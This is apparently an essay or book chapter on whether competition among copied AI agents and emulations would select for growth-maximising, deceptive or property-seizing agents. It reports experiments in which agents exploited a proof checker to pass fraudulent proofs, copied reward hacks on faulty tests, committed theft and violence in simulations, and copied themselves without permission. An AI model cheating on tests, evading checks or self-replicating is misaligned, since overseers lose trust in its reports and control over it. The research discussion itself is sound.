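Among human owners, the thriftiest families gradually end up with most of the wealth. A line of copied agents can grow through thrift too, but it can also grow by winning customers or by borrowing money to make more copies. The fourth premise of the Malthusian argument is that competition among such lines favours agents that spend on little except growth. Whether this is true depends on how agents come to differ and on who decides which of them to copy.

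### The conditions for selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, they must resemble the individuals they derive from, and some variants must multiply faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so software can meet them.

New kinds of AI agent can arise even when copying is exact. Living cells occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA, and selection acts on the resulting differences. Computers can check a copy against the original, so a million copies of a model are normally identical, and selection among identical agents changes nothing. But developers retrain their models and build new systems from parts of old ones. Owners give the same model different tools and instructions, and agents diverge as they learn on the job. Hanson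 expected uploads in a family of a million copies to try hard to be different, as he says twins do when they grow up together.

Copies of an agent inherit almost perfectly whatever is stored in the model itself, but what an agent learns while working disappears when its session ends, unless somebody saves its notes or uses its work to train the next model. Useful traits also cross between lineages. Boudry and Friederich (2024) point out in *The Selfish Machine* that companies constantly borrow from competitors, whereas animals inherit nearly everything from their parents. Such borrowing weakens selection among lineages. If every developer copies a rival's improvement within a few months, the improvement spreads but gives the rival's models little advantage.

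AI agents multiply at unequal rates. Owners run more sessions of the models that customers pay for and retire the others, and while chips are scarce, running more sessions of one model often means running fewer of another. If two models start with equal numbers of sessions and one grows 10 percent a month faster, the faster-growing model will have 91 percent of the total after two years.

Copied agents can therefore meet all three conditions, but so can racehorses and web browsers. The conditions don't determine which traits win.

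### What Hanson expects agents to value

In his 1994 article, Hanson cites a general answer from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. If children inherit their parents' values, after enough generations those values should favour the largest population that technology can sustain, and the fastest sustainable growth when technology improves.

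The Malthusian model of land and population shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, adults spent a fifth of their income on children, and the population held steady at an income of 10. If some families spend a quarter instead, their numbers hold steady at an income of 8. When everyone earns 9, these families grow in number and the others decline. Eventually only the families that spend a quarter remain, income settles at 8, and the land supports 312 workers instead of 200.

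But suppose these families spend so little on themselves that they get only 70 percent as much work done. They then earn 8 only when the others earn 11.4. The others keep multiplying at that income, so the thrifty families die out. Selection favours those who can survive on the lowest pay per unit of work, and they aren't always the ones who spend the least.

For humans this would take many generations, but Hanson expects it to happen quickly among uploads, because they copy fast and faithfully. Lenders would speed it up. They want their money back, so they would look for capable uploads who will work for the lowest wages and adapt to hard conditions. Of the two contract lawyers described earlier, a lender who expects wages to fall would choose Ada, because she can keep up her repayments at a much lower wage than Ben would accept. Soon most uploads would have the values of a few unusual people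 like her.

Hanson thinks selection would, in the long run, favour uploads who maximize the wealth of their lineage, meaning an upload and all of its copies. They would judge every expense by its return, whether on new copies, new skills or rest. Selection would not favour the poorest agents or those most eager to copy themselves.

Suppose three lineages of AI agents each start with $1 million to spend on training or on copies, which cost $10,000 each. A lineage earns little if it has many unskilled copies or only a few skilled ones. If it spends a fraction s of its wealth on copies, its yearly rate of return is 0.8 × √(s(1 − s)), and it reinvests the whole return in the same proportions. The shy lineage spends a tenth of its wealth on copies, the balanced lineage spends half, and the eager lineage spends nine tenths.

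| Years | Copies in the shy lineage | Copies in the balanced lineage | Copies in the eager lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 29 | 269 | 264 |
| 10 | 86 | 1,446 | 773 |
| 20 | 739 | 41,834 | 6,648 |

The eager lineage is the largest for nearly five years, but its wealth grows by only 24 percent a year, compared with 40 percent for the balanced lineage. After 20 years, the balanced lineage has about eleven times as much money. The winners would not be as poor as possible either. Rest that improves work enough to make up for the lost time would survive, while most other leisure might not.

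Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 to make and has a one in ten chance of earning $200,000, and that copies that fail run out of money and lose their hardware. The average profit is $10,000 per copy, but nine in ten copies end. Many people would refuse to create copies on these terms. Hanson expects the winners of this competition to regard such an ending as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. They would still avoid staking their lineage's entire wealth on one gamble, as investors who follow the Kelly rule do, because a loss would leave nothing to reinvest.

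All this assumes that agents own themselves, save money and decide whether to be copied. When a company owns the agents, as in 2026, the company's line of models is the lineage that invests well or badly. An agent's own aims then matter only as far as they affect its work or its owner's decisions.

Training can still give an owned agent something like a desire for wealth. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained agents that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as an account balance or a score. The agents learned to pursue that measure at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they had not trained on. They learned this without any competition between lineages. Few owners would want such an agent, so these agents would spread only if owners failed to notice the problem or made money from them anyway.

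### Groups whose members sacrifice themselves

A lineage might do better still if its members cared more about the lineage than about their own survival. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that selection would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Much of the advantage comes from deleting copies freely. A group can save an emulation when it is most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Every worker is then at its best and none sleeps, which Shulman thinks could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Frequent restarts also keep the workers'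 loyalties from drifting, so they can trust one another.

Even a small advantage would matter when wages are at subsistence. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $10,000 a year and spends all of it on hardware. A superorganism that gets 20 percent more work out of the same hardware can pay up to $12,000 for it. As the superorganism expands, hardware prices rise and wages fall, until emulations that depend on wages and refuse to be deleted can no longer afford their hardware.

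A superorganism could also keep prices up as a cartel does. Its members care only about the group, so they would not make extra copies for their own gain, even if no law stopped them. Shulman also expects superorganisms to be more willing to fight. If a war would kill 90 percent of the winning side, each self-interested individual on that side would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the same losses as routine and replace the dead with new copies.

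Some people may already have suitable values. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a traveller survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Even an emulation that cares only about its own descendants has reason to encourage loyalty among them. If it makes two copies and cares equally about both, it will prefer them to care about each other.

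Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is difficult and often unnecessary. Teams and companies share values more closely than nations do, and he sees no reason why copying should remove the difficulty of sharing values on a large scale. Workers who adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. If the group keeps replacing them with fresh copies of one saved mind, it loses what they learned. A mind that is best on average across many jobs may also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

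Hanson adds that property and contracts can provide most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before it is copied that each copy will start with a certain amount of money, and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Superorganisms would need property rights in any case, to stop other groups from stealing their members. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that includes a whole civilization.

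The two predictions have a lot in common. Hanson also expects some selection for emulations that accept their own end peacefully. He and Shulman disagree mainly about what holds a large group together. Contracts need somebody to enforce them when a copy changes its mind, and a superorganism needs members who stay loyal after they specialise. Shulman's argument about outbidding applies to any more productive group, so it favours groups that use contracts if contracts turn out to be cheaper.

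Owners of AI models already have several of the advantages Shulman describes, without needing loyalty or contracts. They can start every session from the same saved model and end it whenever they like. Agents may also sacrifice themselves without being selected to do so. Notebookcheck reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, agents near the end of their runs joined experiments that could ruin their remaining chance of success.

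### Selfish machines or domestic animals

Hendrycks makes a similar argument about AI systems that people design and sell. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He would often apply the term to an AI system taking over a person's job.

In his scenario, companies give their agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. Careful companies tell an agent never to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught. An agent with the looser limit has all the strict agent's options plus a few more, so it tends to earn more, and competitors adopt it. Competition also pushes companies to hand over more decisions, because checking an agent's work takes time. They give agents access to bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire, and finally the job of designing new agents. By that stage the original designers'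 intentions have little influence.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's three conditions also fit the breeding of dogs. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave unequal numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that agents would probably become selfish if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will want dangerous AI.

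They argue that fierce competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when failures are easy to hide, because a plane crash is obvious without an inspection. Suppose an agent can take a dishonest shortcut that earns its owner an extra $5 per task but brings a $200 fine if someone discovers it. An owner who cares only about money will prefer the dishonest agent if fewer than one shortcut in 40 is discovered. Regulators can weaken this incentive by raising the fine, and inspectors can weaken it by finding more of the shortcuts.

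Boudry and Friederich argue that agents that hide their motives from the people who select them would have to be selfish already, so such deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. This is a good argument about agents that plot against their owners, but it doesn't cover the dishonest shortcut, which could spread without any planning by the agent, because buyers reward results that look good. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system to spread.

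Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI systems can test only how a system behaves, and that such tests are likely to miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These experiments show that agents can take the first step out of human control, though a lasting wild population would also need variation and a steady supply of hardware. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a repeatable way to measure when a group of deployed agents has become able to evolve.

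### When the buyers are AI-run firms

The domestication argument relies on human buyers. Anthropic expects some institutions to consist only of agents in areas where agents are faster or cheaper than people. In such a firm, an AI manager would decide which agents to hire and copy.

The manager would still not want a bookkeeping agent that stole from the firm. It could test thousands of copies before hiring one and might notice dishonesty that a human buyer would miss. Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent AI systems to plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance, and by the same reasoning an AI manager would choose its agents deliberately. Agents that work for AI-run firms may well be honest with their employers and obey them.

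Agents selected to serve a firm would have less reason to be good for anyone else. People breed dogs to be gentle with people, but an AI manager would choose agents that served its firm. If the firm sells to humans, its customers can reject a harmful product, but they don't choose the agents that negotiate with its suppliers or lobby the government. If humans own the firm, they collect the profits and can replace the manager. A firm that owns itself and trades only with similar firms has neither human customers nor human shareholders, so only laws or its own goals would make it consider human interests.

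Planning within each firm also doesn't control which firms grow. Suppose 100 AI-run firms start at the same size. Ninety-nine spend a tenth of their profits on something they value, such as supporting their human founders, and grow by 27 percent a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 30 percent. It would take nearly 200 years to match the other 99 combined, so those firms, or a government, would have plenty of time to respond. If nobody did, agents chosen by the firm that valued only growth would gradually fill the economy, though no one had planned this. With a larger advantage, perhaps from cheating outsiders, that firm would catch up much sooner.

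The objection to Hendrycks is therefore sound as long as humans control enough of the spending or own the firms. The forum post *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* argues that an AI system competing to sell its services to humans would serve them as well as one they owned. The post notes that this argument assumes humans own all the capital.

### How behaviour spreads in experiments

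Recent experiments show that behaviour can spread through groups of agents within minutes. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the software that checked their proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get fraudulent proofs accepted for the other 34. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for useful techniques found the fraudulent ones. Some agents that were reluctant at first adopted the trick under competitive pressure. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, most of the agents never cheated.

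A single run like this can't show how much the example of others influenced the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about the Hugging Face attack. Agents were unlikely to find the secret message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to recruit.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) dealt with this by giving agents built on the same model different information about what their teammates had done. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete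 the task.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they worked in teams and could see each other's earlier work, 4 percent cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94 percent if it contained a cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

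Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where planted honest agents said nothing, 30 percent of the agents were cheating by the last round of the first problem. Warnings from the honest agents kept this to 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

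These are large effects, but they come from imitation. The difference between imitation and selection is clear in the Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for describing how traits evolve:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is 1 if an agent cheats and 0 if it doesn't, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between the agent and its copies. The first term measures selection, and is large if cheats leave more copies than honest agents do. The second covers changes in the agents themselves, including imitation.

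Suppose 10 out of 100 agents cheat. If owners then run three copies of each cheat and one of each honest agent, 30 of the 120 agents cheat, or 25 percent, and the whole increase comes from the first term. If owners instead run one copy of every agent, but 15 honest agents learn to cheat from their teammates, the share also rises to 25 percent, and the whole increase comes from the second term. In Vaid's experiments, the first term was zero because no agent gained extra copies by cheating and the models never changed.

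The distinction matters because imitation can fade quickly. When agents in Vaid's study moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Selection would have left more copies of agents inclined to cheat from the start. Imitation could have the same lasting effect if developers trained new models on work that contained accepted cheats, a possibility Vaid leaves open.

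A simulation by the company Emergence AI came closer to selection because its agents could die. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) reports that the company ran five worlds of ten agents each, where agents had to earn energy and the rules banned theft and violence. According to Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026), agents running GPT-5-mini committed almost no crimes, but many died because they failed at the tasks needed to survive. Agents running Grok 4.1 Fast were violent, and their world collapsed within four days. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but adopted coercive tactics in a mixed world. Neither obeying the rules nor breaking them was enough to survive. The simulation can't show which traits selection would favour, because it had only five worlds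 and didn't copy the survivors.

Vaid's study does include a difference that copies would inherit, because it is part of the models and every new session starts with it. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96 percent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Buyers who read the agents' reports would choose Claude, but those who only counted passed tests would see gpt-5.6-luna succeed almost every time and Claude always fail, and would run more copies of gpt-5.6-luna.

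## What competition might remove from life

When owners run more copies of whichever agent does a job best, any activity an agent pursues for its own sake adds to the owners' costs. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worries that competition would gradually eliminate such activities, and perhaps also the conscious minds that enjoy them. He describes two ways this could happen.

### Minds that hand over their functions

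In the first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an upload's mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent a module that is better at arithmetic to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out to uploads that outsource. Eventually the economy may contain only single modules and huge assemblies of them, none of which is conscious.

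In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that competition among AI agents could produce an immensely rich society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children". His objection doesn't depend on whether minds run on neurons or silicon.

Modules might be hard to swap. If a language module works well only with the arithmetic module that trained alongside it, the most efficient bundle could be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to count on it, because human minds suit the limits of brains, which can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another. An assembly of modules might still be conscious. People generally assume that a company has no consciousness beyond that of its staff, but modules could exchange far more information than colleagues do.

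The forum post *Moloch* imagines humans and conscious emulations owning unconscious workers made from parts of emulated minds. According to the post, this would be no different from running the economy on today's machines, so unconscious workers are not a loss in themselves. The loss comes if the owners also outsource their own minds, or lose what they own.

### Work without play, and the hope from peacocks

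In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive, intense work. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting disappear. People have a taste for these things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will help anyone in future.

One reply is that play and art have always looked useless and have survived anyway. Biologists explain many seemingly useless displays as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health to peahens. Jokes, dancing and poetry may likewise be signs of a quick mind, and future agents might still need such signals.

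Suppose a client would pay a brilliant designer $1,000 more than an ordinary one but can't tell them apart. Writing a witty poem costs a brilliant designer $300 in lost time and an ordinary one $1,200. Only brilliant designers write poems, so the client can trust a poem as a sign that its writer is a brilliant designer.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that signaling would preserve what we value. First, many natural displays serve to attract mates, and copying is asexual. Second, auditing may be cheaper than signaling. Banks already check a borrower's accounts rather than their watch, and if an auditor can verify a designer's ability for $20, the designer has no commercial reason to demonstrate it with a poem. Third, many signals are worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth, and gangs and armies signal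 toughness through violence.

The point about asexual copying is the weakest of these, since companies and governments also show off without looking for mates. The point about auditing is stronger, and copying strengthens it further. Engineers who copied a designer's brain without understanding it might not be able to read her talent from the code, but a client could hire one copy for an hour before ordering a thousand. Records of how other copies fared could even replace flirting. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a copy in a bar who looks up how often copies of him have succeeded with copies of the singer he has just met, and finds that the rate is 87.35 percent.

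### Alexander's prediction and his faint hope

Alexander had already gone further than Bostrom in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He is "pretty sure" that harsh Malthusian competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, necessarily removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies.

Editing speeds up the selection of agents because nobody has to wait for a suitable variant to appear. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives an example. If researchers find a way for an emulation to do the same work with 10 percent less computing, they could license the method for 5 percent of the emulation's wages. When wages barely cover running costs, the modified emulation is still better off after paying the fee, and its copies could take over an industry.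 Research this profitable would attract many researchers.

But competition removes a habit only if a mind without it can do the same work more cheaply and the worker has no surplus to spend on it. For example, a love of music is safe if it helps a worker concentrate. An expensive hobby is also safe if the worker is in a trade with few competitors and keeps the profits.

The same essay offers what Alexander calls "a very faint glimmer of hope", though he warns that it descends into "total crackpottery". He imagines the process ending in an economy of tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely by reflex. From outside, their behaviour would look as regular as physics. People have built patterns that copy themselves in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and patterns in the flow of trade might do the same. Each agent would still take the most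 profitable action without trying to create these patterns, just as a person who buys bread doesn't try to cause a business cycle. The patterns could evolve and perhaps become intelligent, and they might treat the economy beneath them as the laws of nature.

This would not save anything that people value now. The new minds would inherit no human art or memories, and as Alexander notes, they might build their own economy and end up in the same trap. The only reason he gives for expecting such patterns is that simpler rules allow them, and he thinks a singleton is more likely.

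### Hanson's defence of emulation lives

Hanson thinks that emulations could be poor without being miserable. According to Slate Star Codex, he argues that they would live in clean virtual worlds with no hunger and very little crime, and that most would be copies of people who like working hard. In the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 18*, one participant objects that workers who care about luxurious surroundings would lose to workers who ignore them. The reply is that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. A view of the mountains takes almost no computing power to simulate, so there would be little competitive pressure to remove it.

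Alexander finds this unconvincing because employers could also change the workers. Hanson himself suggests that emulations might suppress sexual desire to save time. Alexander adds that employers could use drugs like Adderall that act only on chosen parts of the brain, and that emulations would have no body to suffer side effects. An employer might even control a worker's reward centre directly, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. Such workers would never think, or want to think, about anything except the task.

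In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who think only about their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form. Since these traits helped our ancestors compete, he expects employers to repair and reuse them instead of starting from scratch.

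A simple example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that tiredness reduces a worker's output, so that h hours of work a day produce 20h − h² units. Output peaks at 100 units with a 10-hour day. A worker who would rather stop after 6 hours produces 84. Competition therefore leaves 14 hours for sleep and leisure, but not the other four hours this worker wants. If an edit halves the effect of tiredness, output becomes 20h − h²/2, which peaks at 200 units with a 20-hour day. So Hanson can be right about present minds even if Alexander is right about edited ones.

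Copying also weakens the case for breaks. An employer could give one agent a holiday, then make thousands of short-lived copies that each start work rested and remember enjoying it. Employers would still need to give time off to workers who must remember what they learn from one day to the next.

Hanson doesn't claim that everything would survive. In the 1994 article, he suggests that the wish for children may be the hardest human value to change, but that raising them would usually be a poor investment, because adult copies can also offer new perspectives and cost much less. In his reply to Alexander, he says he offers no long-term assurances and defends only the early period of emulations, when nobody can redesign a mind from scratch.

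### Whether happiness helps work

For the workers, the most important factual question is which mood makes them productive. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that simulated drugs or surgery could set an emulation's mood, so one can't infer it from the emulation's working hours or surroundings. In an unregulated market, owners would choose whichever mood earned them the most.

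Most people today say they are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys, and they report more good feelings than bad. If moderate happiness has helped humans in many places and occupations, it might help emulations too. But Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it signalled health and good prospects, which made people popular. If so, humans may be happier than their work requires, and an employer who could audit workers would have no use for the excess. Workers who are anxious about mistakes might do better in most jobs. Or joyful eagerness might work best, in which case emulations could live in something like paradise.

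Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is true. He also thinks pleasure and pain might disappear from later AI systems, which could work from explicitly stated goals. Because the bad case could be far worse than the original Malthusian poverty, he wants someone to keep the power to intervene, and he wants the workers to be able to end their lives if living becomes worse than death.

Experiments could settle much of this. An employer could run a thousand cheerful copies and a thousand anxious ones on the same job and compare their work. But the results could differ between jobs, and could change whenever engineers altered the minds.

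### Whether a life of work is enough

Some of the disagreement would remain even if the experiments came out well. Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is truly happy working eighteen hours a day, but he objects anyway. *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and he thinks people are entitled to defend values they admit are provincial and arbitrary.

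Hanson answers that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. He counts Alexander among them, since Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding job, and he doubts that only Alexander's few hours of leisure have value. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares critics of emulations to parents thinking of disowning a child, and says they should first study the child's life in detail. He says foragers despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life. He admits that someone who studies emulations carefully and still rejects them may be right.

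Emulations' own opinions would be weaker evidence than usual about whether their lives lacked anything valuable. If employers copied only people who love working, or edited them until they did, the workers would praise their lives whether or not anything valuable was missing. Their testimony, if nobody had tampered with it, could show that they weren't suffering, but not that people who value friendship or art for their own sake were wrong to miss them. Evolution shaped human tastes too, so the same doubt applies in part to our own satisfaction with life.

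People may also disagree about how many uploads there should be. Hanson points out that an upload who agrees to be copied prefers many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents give up leisure to have children. Someone who cares more about how good lives are than about how many there are could accept all his predictions and still want fewer, richer uploads.

### An economy without human customers

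Competition could also remove activity done for humans, even if the agents themselves were happy. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) argues that a seller wants something in return, and an AI company can pay for energy and machines with its own products. Lions would gladly provide demand for meat, but nobody gets rich by feeding them. The post therefore calls it a fallacy to make the common claim that a fully automated economy would have to keep supplying humans with money because companies need customers.

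In *Ascended Economy*, Alexander describes one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to mine steel. Suppose each robot mines three tonnes before it wears out and a new robot takes two tonnes to build. A hundred robots mine 300 tonnes, enough for 150 new ones. After ten rounds there are about 5,800 robots, and neither company has sold anything to a person. The cycle can continue with no purpose other than growth, if that is all the owners want. cousin_it thinks the most likely future is a world of such companies competing for territory.

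Companies also don't gain by giving people money to spend. Suppose a government taxes an owner $100 and gives the money to someone who spends it all on the owner's goods, which cost $60 to make. The owner gets the $100 back but has lost the $60 spent making the goods. Such payments can help when factories sit idle for lack of orders, but orders from other AI companies would help just as much.

An economy wouldn't necessarily drift away from humans by itself. In *Ascended Economy*, Alexander argues that the first companies exist to sell to humans, the next to supply those companies, and so on. Humans are also the original investors, and they have no reason to pay for a loop of companies that gives them nothing. If they own the steel and robot companies, they receive the profits, and the loop is just a way for them to save.

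He thinks the connection could weaken by accident or on purpose. Two pricing algorithms once accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. Small errors could also compound along a supply chain. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99 percent of what its customer wanted, only 37 percent would reach the other end. A rich person might weaken the connection deliberately by endowing an automated charity to pay for mathematics research forever. The charity's preferences would then count in proportion to its money. cousin_it's companies could begin in the same way, if somebody gave them property and told them to grow.

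### What human money would still buy

cousin_it compares humans to small animals beside an automated factory. The animals offer the factory twigs for water, but it can earn more by using the water itself. They lose the water because they don't own it and have nothing else to offer. If they owned it, the factory would have to pay them for it, and if they owned shares in the factory, they could buy water with the dividends. A company that sells to other companies has no reason to refuse a human's money when it is worth as much as anyone else's.

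Suppose people have a right to a tenth of the steel in the example above. They receive 30 tonnes in the first round and about 450 in the tenth. The number of robots grows to about 2,000 instead of 5,800, because people use steel that could have become robots.

Human spending could also preserve some activities that competition would otherwise remove. Slate Star Codex expects people in Hanson's world to spend enough on a cheeseburger to support thousands of emulations for life. They could instead pay emulated musicians to play, or give them time off. Suppose humans receive 1 percent of all income and spend a tenth of that on such things. That is a thousandth of the economy. If the economy has grown 10,000-fold, it is ten times what the whole world produces today.

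Bostrom doubts that private spending would be enough. Conscious agents with hobbies might gradually change or have descendants with other values. If 1 percent of them gave up their hobbies each year and none took them up again, about half would have no hobbies left after 70 years. The survival of such agents is also a public good, because everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they pay. A million people might each value a community of emulated artists at $5 a year, and $1 from each would be enough to support it. But one person's dollar makes almost no difference, so each has reason to keep it and hope the others pay.

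## Whether humans would keep what they own

Humans can spend money on art, leisure or anything else only while they still have it. One contributor to *Superintelligence 18* expects people with capital to do well after full automation, unless others steal too much of it or manoeuvre it away from them. A new tax or a one-sided contract could do the latter legally.

### Hanson's case for security

In 1994, Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and take other people's capital by force. Most societies contain groups that could take over if their members coordinated, yet such groups rarely try. Children could grow up, default on their student loans and stop paying for their parents' pensions, and short people could kill all the tall people. But short people who did this would have to wonder which group would be killed next, and many of them have tall friends.

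Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by other groups, and slaves rebel. He therefore wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He thinks it would be especially unwise to own them or tax them very heavily, and in a footnote he extends this to any AI system capable of wanting to revolt. By that standard, companies' current ownership of every agent would become dangerous if agents developed strong aims of their own.

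Fear of losing its own property restrains the stronger side only if the same rules protect both sides. Suppose humans own property worth 100 and agents own property worth 1,000, and the agents could seize the human property for a net gain of 95 after losing 5 in the fighting. If the seizure made all property less safe and raised the agents' risk of losing everything by 10 percentage points, their expected loss would be 100, and they would do better to leave humans alone. If everyone understood that only humans had lost protection, the agents' risk might rise by just 1 point. Their expected loss would then be 10, and they would come out ahead by seizing the property.

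Rules have sometimes protected only some people. The United States enforced property rights among settlers while taking land from Native Americans, and the taking did not make the settlers' titles less secure.

As the human share shrank, rich agents would have less reason to rob humans. If agents owned 100,000 in the example, even an extra tenth of a percentage point of risk to their own property would cost them more than they gained. But in a Malthusian condition most agents earn only their running costs and own nothing, so they would have little reason to care whether property was safe.

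The analogy also requires that humans be hard to single out. Height varies gradually, but anyone can tell a human from software, so living side by side may not protect humans. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example from Portugal in a footnote to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Inquisitors targeted the richest merchants from families that had converted from Judaism, took their assets, and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they couldn't collect debts from someone in prison. The seizures therefore damaged the whole economy, as Hanson's reasoning would predict, but they continued because the Inquisition kept the proceeds and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

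Owning shares in the same companies as agents might protect humans better than living in the same neighbourhoods would. A mob couldn't loot only the human-owned part of a factory, but a government could still pass a law cancelling all shares held in human names.

### Bostrom's doubts about the market

Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect agents that pursue goals besides growth. He worries about drifting values and free-riding, and also that property rights may be poorly enforced.

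He expects powerful agents that care only about growth to rob others, perhaps by staging a coup, making a series of small attacks, or persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Their victims could rob them in return, but he expects resources to flow on balance to the more productive side. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would protect only existing property. Nobody yet owns the resources of space, and agents bent on growth could claim most of them.

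Drift and free-riding could end the support for art and leisure, and they could also deprive humans of their property. If some people in each generation left their fortunes to AI companions or automated charities, and little wealth came back, the human share would fall without any theft. Defending property against a bad law is also a public good. Suppose a law would take $1,000 from each of a million people and give half of the total to one AI-run firm. Together the people would lose $1 billion, but each would have reason to let the others pay for the campaign against the law. The firm would gain $500 million, so it would have reason to pay for its own lobbyists.

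Bostrom thinks the less efficient side might survive an open fight over property. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can form alliances, and these could include both agents who live for growth and agents who don't. Mind-scanning might let an agent prove that it had permanently committed itself to one alliance. Rival coalitions would then bid for members, and some agents with hobbies might join the eventual winner and be permanently safe. Biological humans could bring property to an alliance, but they would be less attractive members if nobody could inspect their motives or make them permanent as reliably. Bostrom considers this route to safety costly and risky even for those who survive it.

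### When states and firms no longer need people

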